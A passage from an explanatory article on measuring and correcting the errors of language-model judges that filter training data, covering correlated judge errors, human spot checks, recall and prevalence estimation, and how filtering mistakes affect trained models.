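Rao and Callison-Burch found far more repetition. From each of seven sets of human ratings, they took the 12 items on which Jev was most confidently wrong and checked how three language models had rated them. The models repeated Jev's exact wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with an expected 50.3% if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, a second classifier-like model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Higher-priced models, one from each of the same three companies, did little better, repeating 94.8% of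 Jev's confident errors.

These results conflict less than they seem to, for several reasons:

- Rao and Callison-Burch selected the most confident errors, which may come from items that mislead many models. Among the confident errors, repetition exceeded chance by 46 points. Among all of Jev's errors, it did so by 19 to 34 points on six sets and 9 on the seventh.
- Some of the errors may not be errors. Of the 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. RuVerBench, by contrast, excluded ambiguous criteria.
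- The seven sets mostly used graded scales, on which the language models tended to give lower ratings than people. That shared tendency is part of why even the chance figure is about 50%.

On HealthBench's yes/no questions, which are a closer comparison, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%. That is much closer to the 28% and 34% on RuVerBench. A second model is therefore likely to help more when the rules are clear than when people would disagree about them.

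Rao and Callison-Burch also cite two studies from 2025 that point towards shared errors. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that larger, more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Replacing both judges with better models could therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share they have in common.

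In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, taking the median verdict of several judges never significantly beat the most accurate single judge. The researchers also simulated cascades, in which a cheap model judges every item and passes the ones it is unsure about to a language model. With inexpensive language models as the second stage, a cascade starting with Jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the confidence threshold was chosen on the test items. But on seven of nine sets, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

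A developer can measure the correlation for a particular filter by running both judges on the same labelled items. If the judges have similar error rates, then:

r = (share on which both err − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The calculation has to treat true matches and non-matches separately, because two judges might share their false yes verdicts but not their false noes.

### High agreement without evidence of accuracy

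Developers sometimes check a judge only by comparing it with another model. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates training transcripts for agents that delegate work to other agents. A judge running on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept 2,871 of the 4,413 transcripts. GPT-6 Sol then judged a random sample of 100 transcripts from the unfiltered set and reached the same overall decision on 91 of them.

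If both judges accepted about 65% of transcripts, chance would produce 55% agreement, so 91% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80. The two judges are clearly responding to many of the same features. However, the comparison used no human labels, so it can't show whether those features made the transcripts good. Since the judges disagreed on 9% of the sample, their error rates must average at least 4.5%. But agreement would also be 91% if each judge were wrong on 15% of the transcripts and both were wrong on the same 10.5%.

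The researchers accurately describe the comparison as a test of how sensitive the filter is to the choice of judge. They also treat the result as support for using model judges to filter the data, but agreement between judges is not enough to support that. GLM-5.2 was the default model throughout the pipeline, including for generating the transcripts. If it cannot recognise a certain flaw, it could both generate transcripts with that flaw and approve them.

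Agreement among model judges can also hide a real dispute about what a rule means. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, one of three Thai bar examiners was much stricter than the other two about a missing legal citation. On the three affected answers, 22 of the 26 model judges gave average marks in or near the two lenient examiners' range, three gave averages between the lenient and strict marks, and only GPT-5.4 Nano's average was close to the strict examiner's mark.

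Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among three of the models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) and 0.36 among the three examiners. Without the three contested answers, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. The models therefore agreed with each other more than the examiners did almost entirely because they used the same reading of one disputed point. All three models mentioned the missing citation in their justifications but treated it as a less serious fault than the strict examiner did.

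The majority reading may well be better, and three answers are a small sample, but a vote among models can't establish which reading is better. According to the study, a developer who picks the judge that agrees best with the average human mark will also tend to pick the majority's reading. A panel of models could likewise be unanimous about whether machine kneading counts as kneading, even though bakers disagree among themselves.

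### Using a different kind of check

A second check is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that generates tasks for computer-operating agents and filters them in two ways. Language models vote on qualities such as whether a task is clear and whether an agent could carry it out. A model also attempts each task, to confirm that it is solvable and that the automatic scoring tracks success. According to the paper, ambiguous or impossible instructions show up only when an agent tries to follow them. Similarly, for the folding rule, a program that calculates the water percentage would fail for different reasons from a language model judge.

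A developer can also make the judge solve the task and commit to an answer before it sees the candidate answer, then accept the candidate only if the two match. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, cites a July 2026 study in which a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it reasoned step by step with the candidate in view, but only 1.2% when it committed to its own answer first. Gozel also examined the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 relevant prompts made the judge commit to an answer first, so developers who want this step have to add it themselves.

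Gozel tested the method on four small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions in batches, and a search kept the ones that scored best on a combination of visible tests and a verdict from Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel then counted the solutions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests. Two tasks were too easy to produce any. The other two gave opposite results, shown here as counts out of 96 solutions in each of two runs.

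| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping number ranges | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the duration task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations, so the judge approved candidates that made the same mistake. In one run, the final solutions passed the same share of hidden tests as the judge's solution. Having the judge commit to its own solution first stops a persuasive candidate from swaying it, but doesn't help when the judge can't do the task.

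A developer can check this beforehand by having the judge solve some tasks with known answers. Gozel gave each judge three attempts at every task, which cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither solved the duration task. Haiku solved the range-merging task all three times, but Opus solved it only once. A judge that solves a task one time in three will often commit to a wrong answer, so Opus's perfect results as a judge on that task may be partly luck. Three attempts are too few to measure precisely how often Opus solves the task.

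Commit-first judging suits questions with one right answer. When many answers are acceptable, a judge might reject a good candidate because it differs from the judge's own answer. Deciding whether the folding rule applies doesn't involve a candidate solution, but the judge could still calculate the water percentage from the task alone before seeing the rule. With the 55% dough made with 70% rye flour, it would commit to 55% before learning that 70 is inside the rule's range. No study here tested this version, and a judge that divides by the weight of the whole dough would still commit to the wrong figure.

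## Checking a sample by hand

Several models can agree on the same wrong answer, so a developer needs people to work out the right answers for at least some items. In a spot check, people review a sample of the judge's verdicts. From a few hundred labels, the developer can tell how much of the kept data is sound and roughly how many good items the filter removed.

### The procedure

Suppose a judge has applied the folding rule to 10,000 baking tasks. A careful check would go like this:

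1. Draw random samples from both the kept tasks and the dropped tasks, and note how many tasks each pile contains.
2. Shuffle the samples together and hide the judge's verdicts and reasons.
3. Have two people who know baking answer the judge's question about every task, without consulting each other.
4. Calculate how often they agree, then have them settle their differences, with a third person deciding where they can't.
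5. Reveal the verdicts and sort the judge's errors by kind.
6. Revise the rule, the prompt or the code, starting with the most common kind of error.
7. Run the new version and check it on tasks that played no part in the revision.

Sorting the errors shows which fix to make first, such as moving the arithmetic into code or explaining in the prompt what counts as evidence of a wet dough.

Disagreements between the reviewers are also useful, because a point they have to clarify for each other is probably missing from the judge's prompt too. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to find research papers that discuss the limitations of language models, and tested it on 445 abstracts that people had rated from 0 to 5. The annotators' average kappa was only 0.27 in the first round. They discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines between rounds, and kappa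 rose to 0.57.

A revised prompt needs to be checked on fresh tasks because it may score well on the old sample by luck. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on the same 100 tasks, and each prompt's true accuracy is 90%. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 94% on average. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing models with imperfect judges, therefore recommends using one set of labels to choose the judge and a separate set to measure it.

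### Why the dropped items matter

A sample of kept items measures only precision. In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, the judge kept 1,400 of 10,000 items, including 450 of the 500 true matches. Someone who read only the kept items would see the same mixture whether the filter had dropped 50 matches or 5,000.

To estimate recall, the developer needs the size of each pile and the share of good items in each sample:

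recall = (kept items × good share of kept) / (kept items × good share of kept + dropped items × good share of dropped)

The recall estimate has to account for the size of each pile. Suppose reviewers check 100 items from each pile and find 32 matches among the kept items and one among the dropped. The sample counts alone give a recall of 32 / 33, or 97%. But each kept item in the sample represents 14 items and each dropped one represents 86, so the estimate is 448 / (448 + 86), or 84%.

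### Firefly's audit

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited both the tasks their judge accepted and those it rejected. Their pipeline generates training tasks for agents that use online tools, such as a tool that looks up when a web address was registered. A language model explores the tools and writes tasks from the results, and a judge then screens them. The judge accepted 5,144 of 9,275 candidates.

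The researchers randomly sampled 50 tasks that had passed and 50 that had failed, then shuffled them together. Human annotators, who did not know which group a task came from, judged whether the instructions were clear enough to act on, whether only one answer was defensible, and whether a tool's output supported every part of the recorded answer. They also rated how realistic each task was.

| | Clear instructions | One answer | Supported answer | All three | Realism (1 to 5) |
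|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 84% | 82% | 80% | 78% | 4.50 |
| Rejected | 64% | 66% | 72% | 38% | 4.28 |

The judge clearly separated better tasks from worse ones, but the figures are imprecise because each group had 50 tasks. The 95% interval, which is the range of plausible true shares given the sample, is about 65% to 87% for the passed tasks and 26% to 52% for the rejected ones.

If the percentages hold for the whole collection, the filter kept about 4,012 good tasks and dropped about 1,570. It kept about 72% of the good tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 79%, and removed about 69% of the faulty ones. Filtering raised the share of good tasks from about 60% to 78%. An audit of only the passed tasks would not have detected the loss of good tasks.

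"Good" here means that a task met the annotators' three criteria, which differ from the judge's five. The judge checked whether the answer was checkable, whether there was only one answer, whether the outputs were readable, whether the task was realistic, and whether its stated difficulty was right. It may have correctly rejected some of the 1,570 tasks for a mislabelled difficulty, which the annotators never assessed. The 72% therefore measures how well the filter selected tasks the annotators considered good. If many tasks were correctly rejected for mislabelled difficulty, it understates how well the judge followed its own instructions.

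The audit also tested the claim by Lu and colleagues that their pipeline's answers are correct by construction because the model takes them from real tool outputs. The annotators found an unsupported part in the recorded answers of 10 of the 50 passed tasks. The 11 passed tasks that failed any criterion had 27 failures between them, so at least five failed all three. Those tasks are far from borderline, and reading them closely might show the developer what the judge is missing.

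### How many items to check

The table shows how precisely a random sample of each size measures the judge's accuracy. The middle column gives the 95% interval when reviewers find 90% of the verdicts correct. The last column gives the highest plausible error rate when they find no errors.

| Verdicts checked | 90% correct in the sample | No errors in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% to 96% | up to 6% |
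| 100 | 83% to 94% | up to 3% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% | up to 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | up to 0.3% |

If the true error rate is e, the chance that n random items contain no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 3% and 100 items, that chance is about 5%. In general, a sample of n items with no errors rules out error rates above roughly 3/n, with about 95% confidence.

Checking 100 verdicts estimates the error rate about as precisely for 10,000 items as for 10 million, because both piles are much larger than the sample. But the same error rate means more lost items in a larger pile. In the earlier example, one match among 100 dropped items means the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 5.4%. Across 8,600 dropped items, that is 15 to 470 lost matches, so recall could be anywhere from 97% down to 49%.

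### Looking for rare errors

When errors are rare, reviewers can find more of them by concentrating on doubtful items, such as those on which two runs of the judge disagree, those that a second model would accept, or doughs whose water content is close to a limit.

Suppose 600 of the 8,600 dropped tasks are doubtful and the other 8,000 look clear. Reviewers check 100 of each and find seven missed matches among the doubtful tasks and none among the clear ones. Each sampled doubtful task represents six tasks and each clear one represents 80, so the developer estimates 7 × 6 = 42 missed matches in total. Applying the raw rate of seven in 200 to all 8,600 tasks would give about 300, because doubtful tasks are overrepresented in the sample.

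The seven mistakes are useful for revising the rule, but the estimate of 42 is less reliable than it looks. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 100 clear tasks is still consistent with an error rate of 3%, which would mean 240 more missed matches. If the developer needs a firm figure for recall, most of the extra checking has to be done on the large group of clear rejections.

Another way to estimate recall is to start with items already known to match. *Essential-Web v1.0* did this for mathematics, using 16,199 pages from 42 web addresses whose pages people had judged at least 90% mathematical. A filter based on labels from the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct kept 98.0% of these pages and only 0.5% of the whole collection. The same method gave a recall of 94.9% for pages about code.

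Nobody had to search the rejected pages for missed mathematics. But a page on a mathematics site is probably easier to recognise than a proof on a gardening forum, so recall on scattered material could be lower. A developer testing the folding rule could similarly add 200 matching tasks to the pool before filtering, as long as they include awkward ones, such as recipes in cups and doughs the writer only describes.

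### Correcting the judge's yes-rate

Sometimes a developer wants to know only how common something is, such as the share of hazardous documents in a collection. The judge's yes-rate is a biased answer, since it includes false yeses and leaves out false noes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from 1978 that Rogan and Gladen devised for screening tests:

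true share = (observed yes-rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, the judge said yes to 14% of the items. With recall and specificity both at 90%, the true share is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. The correction estimates this share but can't identify which yeses are false, so it doesn't clean the dataset.

At low base rates, the result depends heavily on the specificity. If it were really 93%, the same 14% would imply a true share of 8.4%, and if it were 87%, the answer would be 1.3%. When the judge has labelled a very large pool, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled sample:

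standard error ≈ √[(1 − b)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + b² × recall × (1 − recall) / m₁] / (recall + specificity − 1)

Here b is the true share, m₀ is the number of labelled items whose true answer is no, and m₁ is the number whose true answer is yes. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value.

A developer who has labelled a random sample by hand could also skip the judge and use the share of yeses in that sample. Lee and colleagues find that, for a judge with 90% recall and specificity, the correction is more precise than hand labels alone only if the true share is between about 17% and 83%. If recall and specificity are equal and below about 85%, hand labels alone are always more precise. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and none was good enough to make the correction more precise.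 GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two approaches. It starts from the hand-labelled share and adjusts it if the judge's verdicts suggest that the sample was unrepresentative:

true share = yes share by hand + λ × (judge's yes-rate in the pool − judge's yes-rate in the sample)

In the version called PPI++, the developer chooses the multiplier λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a 5% base rate and a judge with 90% recall and specificity, λ is about 0.32. If the judge flags 17% of the sample but only 14% of the pool, the sample probably contains too many matches, and the method lowers the estimate by about one percentage point.

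These are the approximate 95% margins of error for that judge and base rate, assuming a very large pool and 400 randomly chosen items labelled by hand.

| Method | Margin around 5% |
|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±2.1 points |
| Yes-rate correction | ±3.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.8 points |

The yes-rate correction is more useful when the labelled items have a different base rate from the pool. Suppose the developer has an old test set in which half the answers are yes, and the judge also labels half of it yes because its false yeses and false noes cancel out. Basic prediction-powered inference, with λ set to 1, would give a bias estimate of zero and leave the pool's estimate at 14%. The yes-rate correction would still give 5%, since a change in base rate doesn't by itself change recall or specificity. Lee and colleagues confirm the difference in simulations where only the base rate changes.

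### Deciding whether a dataset passes

Feng and colleagues use a judge's error rates to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. They designed the test to certify models, but it also works for a filtered dataset, where "yes" means that an item is faulty.

Suppose a developer will accept a dataset only if fewer than 10% of its items are faulty, and the judge flags 90% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones. If exactly 10% of the items were faulty, the judge would flag 18% of the dataset (9% faulty and 9% sound). The test subtracts a safety margin from this figure, which is larger when fewer human labels are used to estimate the judge's error rates. With 10,000 judged items and 100 human labels, ten of them on faulty items, the dataset passes at the usual 5% risk of a wrong pass only if the judge flags fewer than about 13%. With 1,000 labels in the same proportions, the threshold rises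 to about 16%.

The margin protects against approving a bad dataset, but it can also cause a good one to fail. At a threshold of 13%, a dataset with 5% faulty items would usually fail, because the judge would flag about 14%. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered methods usually recognised acceptable systems more often than this test did, especially when the judge was poor. The researchers argue that their method has the advantage of showing the judge's error rates, which helps the developer choose a better judge.

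### When the correction fails

The yes-rate correction divides by recall + specificity − 1, so it becomes unstable as the judge's performance approaches chance. When the divisor is 0.8, a one-point error in the observed yes-rate changes the corrected share by 1.25 points; when it is 0.1, the same error changes the share by 10 points. The formula can also return a negative share. This happens if a judge with an estimated specificity of 90%, and so an expected false-positive rate of 10%, labels only 8% of the pool yes. The specificity estimate is then probably too low for that pool, or random error has distorted one of the figures.

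Error rates measured on one kind of material can do more damage when applied to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Mistral Large, one of the judges, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (recall + specificity − 1 = 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38).

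| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts, and its interval did not reflect this error. PPI++ at least got the direction right but overestimated the lead. A developer could make the same mistake by measuring a judge on tidy recipes and applying the resulting correction to forum questions about dough. Fiedler recommends reporting recall and specificity, with their uncertainty, for each population. If these look poor, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable answer.

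Error rates from a sample weighted toward near misses, such as 76% doughs, will be too high for a pool of ordinary recipes unless the developer first corrects for the weighting. Very small samples are also risky because the usual formulas rely on approximations that are inaccurate when faulty items are rare. Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial intervals in those cases.

### When the reviewers are wrong

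All these calculations treat the human label as correct, but reviewers make mistakes too, as the clinicians in the TrialTriage comparison did. If a judge and a reviewer are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on only 90.5% of items, so the judge will seem less accurate than it is. It will seem more accurate if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Reviewers' errors do the most harm when the judge has rejected many items and nearly all the rejections are correct. Suppose reviewers check 200 of the 8,600 rejected items, and each wrongly sees a match in 2% of the non-matches. A single reviewer would report about four false matches and find only about one real match that the judge missed. Someone therefore has to confirm every apparent miss before the developer uses the count to estimate how many matches the judge missed in all 8,600.

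Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, found mistakes in the opposite direction. On a standard collection of search queries and passages, they examined cases where a reasoning model had judged a passage relevant but human annotators had labeled it irrelevant. They concluded that in most of these cases the annotators were wrong because they had taken too narrow a view of relevance.

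If reviewers recheck only the items on which the judge and the original label disagree, the judge's measured accuracy can only stay the same or rise, because they may find labels that were wrong but will miss items that both got wrong. To reduce this bias, reviewers should also recheck some of the items on which the two agreed.

If nobody has settled the disagreements between a judge and a human labeller, it is more accurate to report them as disagreements than as judge errors. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested a judge that decides whether a chatbot playing a professional has admitted to being an AI. The author labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and disagreed with the judge on nine. Taking the human labels as correct gives the judge a precision of 94.1% and a recall of 98.2%, but the paper notes that the comparison doesn't establish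 which label was right in those nine cases.

### Seeing the judge's answer first

Reviewers work faster if they only have to correct the judge's answers, but seeing an answer may influence theirs. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had two annotators check a model's yes/no labels for the emotions that Polish texts evoke. The annotators first corrected the model's labels, and in a later test they labelled texts without seeing its answers. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels for another 160 texts.

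On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement about the yes labels, the annotators scored 0.791 with each other and 0.818 and 0.803 with the model. This could mean the model was more reliable than either annotator. If two people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree with each other on 82% of yes/no items, but a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 90%. But the same pattern would appear if the annotators leaned towards an answer they had just seen. The slight fall in the blind test suggests that this influence was small, but blind labels are still worth the extra time in a spot check, because its purpose is to measure the judge. Reviewers can still read the judge's reasons afterwards, when they settle disagreements.

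*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) reports a similar result for labelling the topics of conversations. Kappa was 0.617 between the model and people, compared with 0.581 between people. The gap is small and each comparison used only 100 examples, so the model seems to have done about as well as another annotator.

### When people barely agree

Low agreement between reviewers may mean that the question has no settled answer. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.17 between two sets of human labels for 90 items in an astronomy pilot, even though the instructions included ordered decision steps and worked examples. Five models agreed with the professional team about as poorly (kappas of 0.17 to 0.26), but two of the strongest models reached 0.60 with each other. Newer models did no better against the human labels. The paper proposes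 using fewer categories with checkable conditions and measuring agreement between people before scoring any judge. When human agreement is this low, a developer would learn little from a judge's score and should rewrite the rule first.

Kappa can also be low because nearly every item has the same answer. *SpecEval* (2025) had three people decide whether chatbot responses complied with written rules. The kappas for the three pairs of raters were 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02, which the paper attributes to most responses being compliant. This is only partly reassuring, because a kappa near zero means two raters picked out the same violations no more often than chance would predict.

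A hand check is more informative when the sample is balanced across labels. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) checked a classifier of users' messages on 100 of 3,171 messages, balanced between the classifier's two labels so that easy agreement on one common label would not inflate the result. The three annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.51, while the classifier agreed with their majority at a kappa of only 0.20 to 0.40, depending on the task.

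### Asking reviewers the judge's question

The wording of a question affects people's answers as well as models'. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared people's answers about facts with their answers about rules based on the same facts. They wrote four sets of rules, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each set prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

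One group of participants saw only the features and reported which were present, and the researchers counted any reported feature as a violation. Another group saw the rule and decided whether the item broke it. Each group gave 20 labels for each of 2,000 items in every setting. The factual answers produced more violations than the rule judgments in all four settings, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. The difference between the two groups' answers was statistically significant for 38% of the meals.

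When any one of three features counts as a violation, a single careless yes is enough to record one, but that can't fully explain the gap, because people who answered factual questions also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. The gap remained even when they were told what the features would be used to judge, such as whether a meal was healthy.

A spot check can run into the same problem if the judge decides whether a rule applies while the reviewers check its individual conditions. Reviewers asked "Is this dough wet?" may say yes to a 62% hydration dough that they would exclude if asked "Does the advice to fold apply here?" Part of the measured error would then come from the difference between the questions. The effect may be smaller for baking, because people may hesitate to accuse someone of breaking a rule, and deciding whether advice about dough applies involves no accusation.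 It is still safer to give reviewers the filter's question and ask about individual conditions afterwards, when they explain their verdicts.

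## What filtering errors do to the trained model

A developer can measure a judge's error rates by checking its answers by hand, but the same rates can be tolerable in one filter and seriously harmful in another. The harm depends mostly on what the filter does when the judge answers yes and on how much the model learns from a single item.

### The same error rates in two filters

Suppose a developer wants to remove the hazardous documents that make up 1% of a collection of one million. The judge has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 98%.

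| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the collection | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Removed | 9,500 | 19,800 |
| Left for training | 500 | 970,200 |

The filter deletes about two harmless documents for every hazardous one. The developer might accept this loss because the 19,800 harmless documents deleted are only 2% of the harmless text, and web text is plentiful. The 500 hazardous documents that the filter misses are a greater worry. Filtering reduces the hazardous share of the dataset from 1% to about 0.05%, but a few of the missed documents might still contain everything the developer wanted to keep from the model.

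Suppose a judge with the same error rates selects examples for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular kind of task. Each example pairs a rule, such as the folding rule, with a baking task, and 1% of 100,000 candidate pairs are true matches. The filter keeps 950 good pairs and 1,980 bad ones, so about two-thirds of the training set would teach the model to follow advice that doesn't apply. The 50 good pairs it rejects matter much less, because the developer can write more tasks. Each bad pair also has more influence than a bad web page, since it is one of about 3,000 examples instead of one of a million.

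The harm a bad example does also depends on the training method. A model that learns by imitation copies the wrong response. In reinforcement learning, where the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for correct ones, a wrong recorded answer penalises correct attempts. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model on the Firefly tasks, about 22% of which had failed their human audit. Its success rate on held-out tasks still rose from 28.1% to 41.5%, and it also improved on public benchmarks. A dataset can therefore be useful even if many of its tasks are faulty, but without a comparison run on cleaner tasks, nobody knows how much the faults reduced the improvement.

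### Errors that follow a pattern

Error rates also don't show which items the judge gets wrong. Suppose 1,000 baking tasks match the folding rule. Of these, 800 state a percentage inside the range, and the other 200 are borderline or implicit, like the 76% dough and the very sticky dough with no figures. Two judges each have a recall of 80%.

| | Clear matches | Borderline or implicit matches |
|---|---|---|
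| In the pool | 800 | 200 |
| Kept by a judge with random errors | 640 | 160 |
| Kept by an over-literal judge | 800 | 0 |

The first judge produces a smaller version of the original pool, and collecting more tasks makes up for the loss. Collecting more tasks doesn't fix the second judge's dataset, which contains only easy matches, because the judge adds only more of them. A model trained on that dataset never sees the folding advice applied to a dough described only as sticky. It may learn to use the advice only when a task states a percentage, which would reproduce the judge's mistake.

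That last step is an inference from how models learn from examples. The training experiments below measure the effect of a whole filter, or of errors that researchers added at random, not of an over-literal judge. A developer could test the prediction by training one model on each dataset and comparing their answers about sticky doughs.

A filter can have high precision and still drop good examples. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports a human check of a model filter on samples of 50 examples per dataset. Both annotators accepted at least 88% of what the filter had kept, and the filter was generally stricter than they were. The kept examples were therefore mostly sound, but the filter may still have dropped the harder good ones.

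The pattern of errors also matters when a filter removes hazardous documents. Missing every lecture transcript could leave a complete course in the training data, rather than the scattered fragments left by missing 5% of hazardous documents at random. The expert-labelled examples for the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* came almost entirely from scientific papers, so the classifier might have missed the same knowledge in another form. To reduce that risk, the researchers had a model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, articles and exams, and added these to the classifier's training examples.

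### Training with and without the filter

The most direct way to measure a filter's effect is to train the same models with and without it. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a customer-support system at Airbnb. Support staff had rated suggested replies and help documents while handling real cases. A model judge then removed examples that followed the prompt poorly or in which a rating conflicted with what the staff member told the customer. It removed 14.3% of the training examples for the models that find and rank documents, and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies.

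| Measure (0 to 1) | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of relevant documents in the top 75 | 0.708 | 0.670 |
| Precision of the top 8 documents | 0.402 | 0.394 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.703 | 0.696 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.131 | 0.112 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.880 | 0.880 |

Zhao and colleagues report gains in recall and citations and no statistically significant change in the other three measures. Discarding a third of the reply-writing examples therefore did no measurable harm. However, three of the results without the filter (0.670, 0.394 and 0.112) are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for models trained on a different set of annotations. This may be a coincidence, but the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

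The researchers also ran no control in which they removed the same number of examples at random. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) shows why such a control is useful, although the filters it tests are not model judges. One flags an example when a model trained on other examples predicts a different label. On one corpus, filtering raised F1 by only 0.013, but F1 was 0.135 higher than after random removal. On RuCoLA, a Russian corpus of 8,524 examples, filtering did not improve on the full dataset but did beat random removal. Without the control, a developer might conclude that the RuCoLA filter had picked the wrong examples, when it had picked better than chance and losing data had cancelled the benefit.

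The gain from filtering also depends on how many bad examples the pool contains. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) used simple automatic checks to remove synthetic examples that copied their source or were in the wrong language. The trained models' scores rose by between 0.17 and 2.34 points in six languages. The gain was small in English, where such faults were rare, and larger in Hindi and Swahili, where they were common. If a pool is already clean, even a good filter can improve it only slightly, and it still removes some good examples.

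### Hazardous text at full scale

*Deep Ignorance* reports on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The simpler of its two main filters removed every document that the keyword check caught. The two-stage filter added the classifier.

On a labelled test set, the keyword filter had 98.2% recall and 44.0% precision. Its precision on the pretraining data was probably much lower, because more than a third of the test documents were hazardous. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, while the two-stage filter, with a classifier threshold of 0.5, removed only 0.94%. If the two-stage filter removed exactly the hazardous documents, only about one in nine of the keyword filter's removals was correct.

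The table gives the models' average scores in percent. Scores on the hazardous-knowledge tests are a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, and guessing would score 25%. The final phase is a shorter round of training on selected text.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in final phase | Hazardous knowledge | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 29.9 | 55.5 |
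| Keywords | Two-stage | 30.4 | 57.9 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 30.5 | 57.4 |
| Two-stage | Keywords | 31.0 | 56.2 |

Every combination removed more than half of the above-chance hazardous knowledge. The keyword filter's many false positives lowered general ability by about half a point at most. The four filtered models differ too little to rank, since the score on one general test alone varied between 47% and 54%. The lost knowledge was also hard to restore in the main filtered models, even with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, though these models could still use hazardous information in their prompts.

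General tests may miss the main harm from mistakenly removing documents, because those documents tend to resemble the ones the filter is meant to remove. For example, a keyword filter for dangerous virology will delete more harmless virology than harmless poetry.

### Adding label errors on purpose

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to prevent the models from learning Spanish. To simulate false noes, they left varying shares of the Spanish stories unlabelled, so the filter let them through. Even a small share quickly made the filtered model better at predicting Spanish text.

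They compared filtering with a method that confines the unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the network:

1. Before training, reserve a small part of each layer for Spanish.
2. When the model trains on a story labelled Spanish, update only the reserved part.
3. When it trains on a story confidently labelled English, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest learns to work without it.
4. When it trains on an unlabelled story, update everything as usual.
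5. After training, set the reserved part to zero.

The missed Spanish stories go through step 4, but they still mostly change the reserved part because the network has already begun to handle Spanish there. Step 5 therefore deletes most of what the model learned from them. When 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model ended up knowing as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. With a filter, the model learns from all 144 million missed tokens.

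Shilov and colleagues also varied the rates of false yeses and false noes together. Unless recall was perfect, their method removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, but usually left it slightly worse at English.

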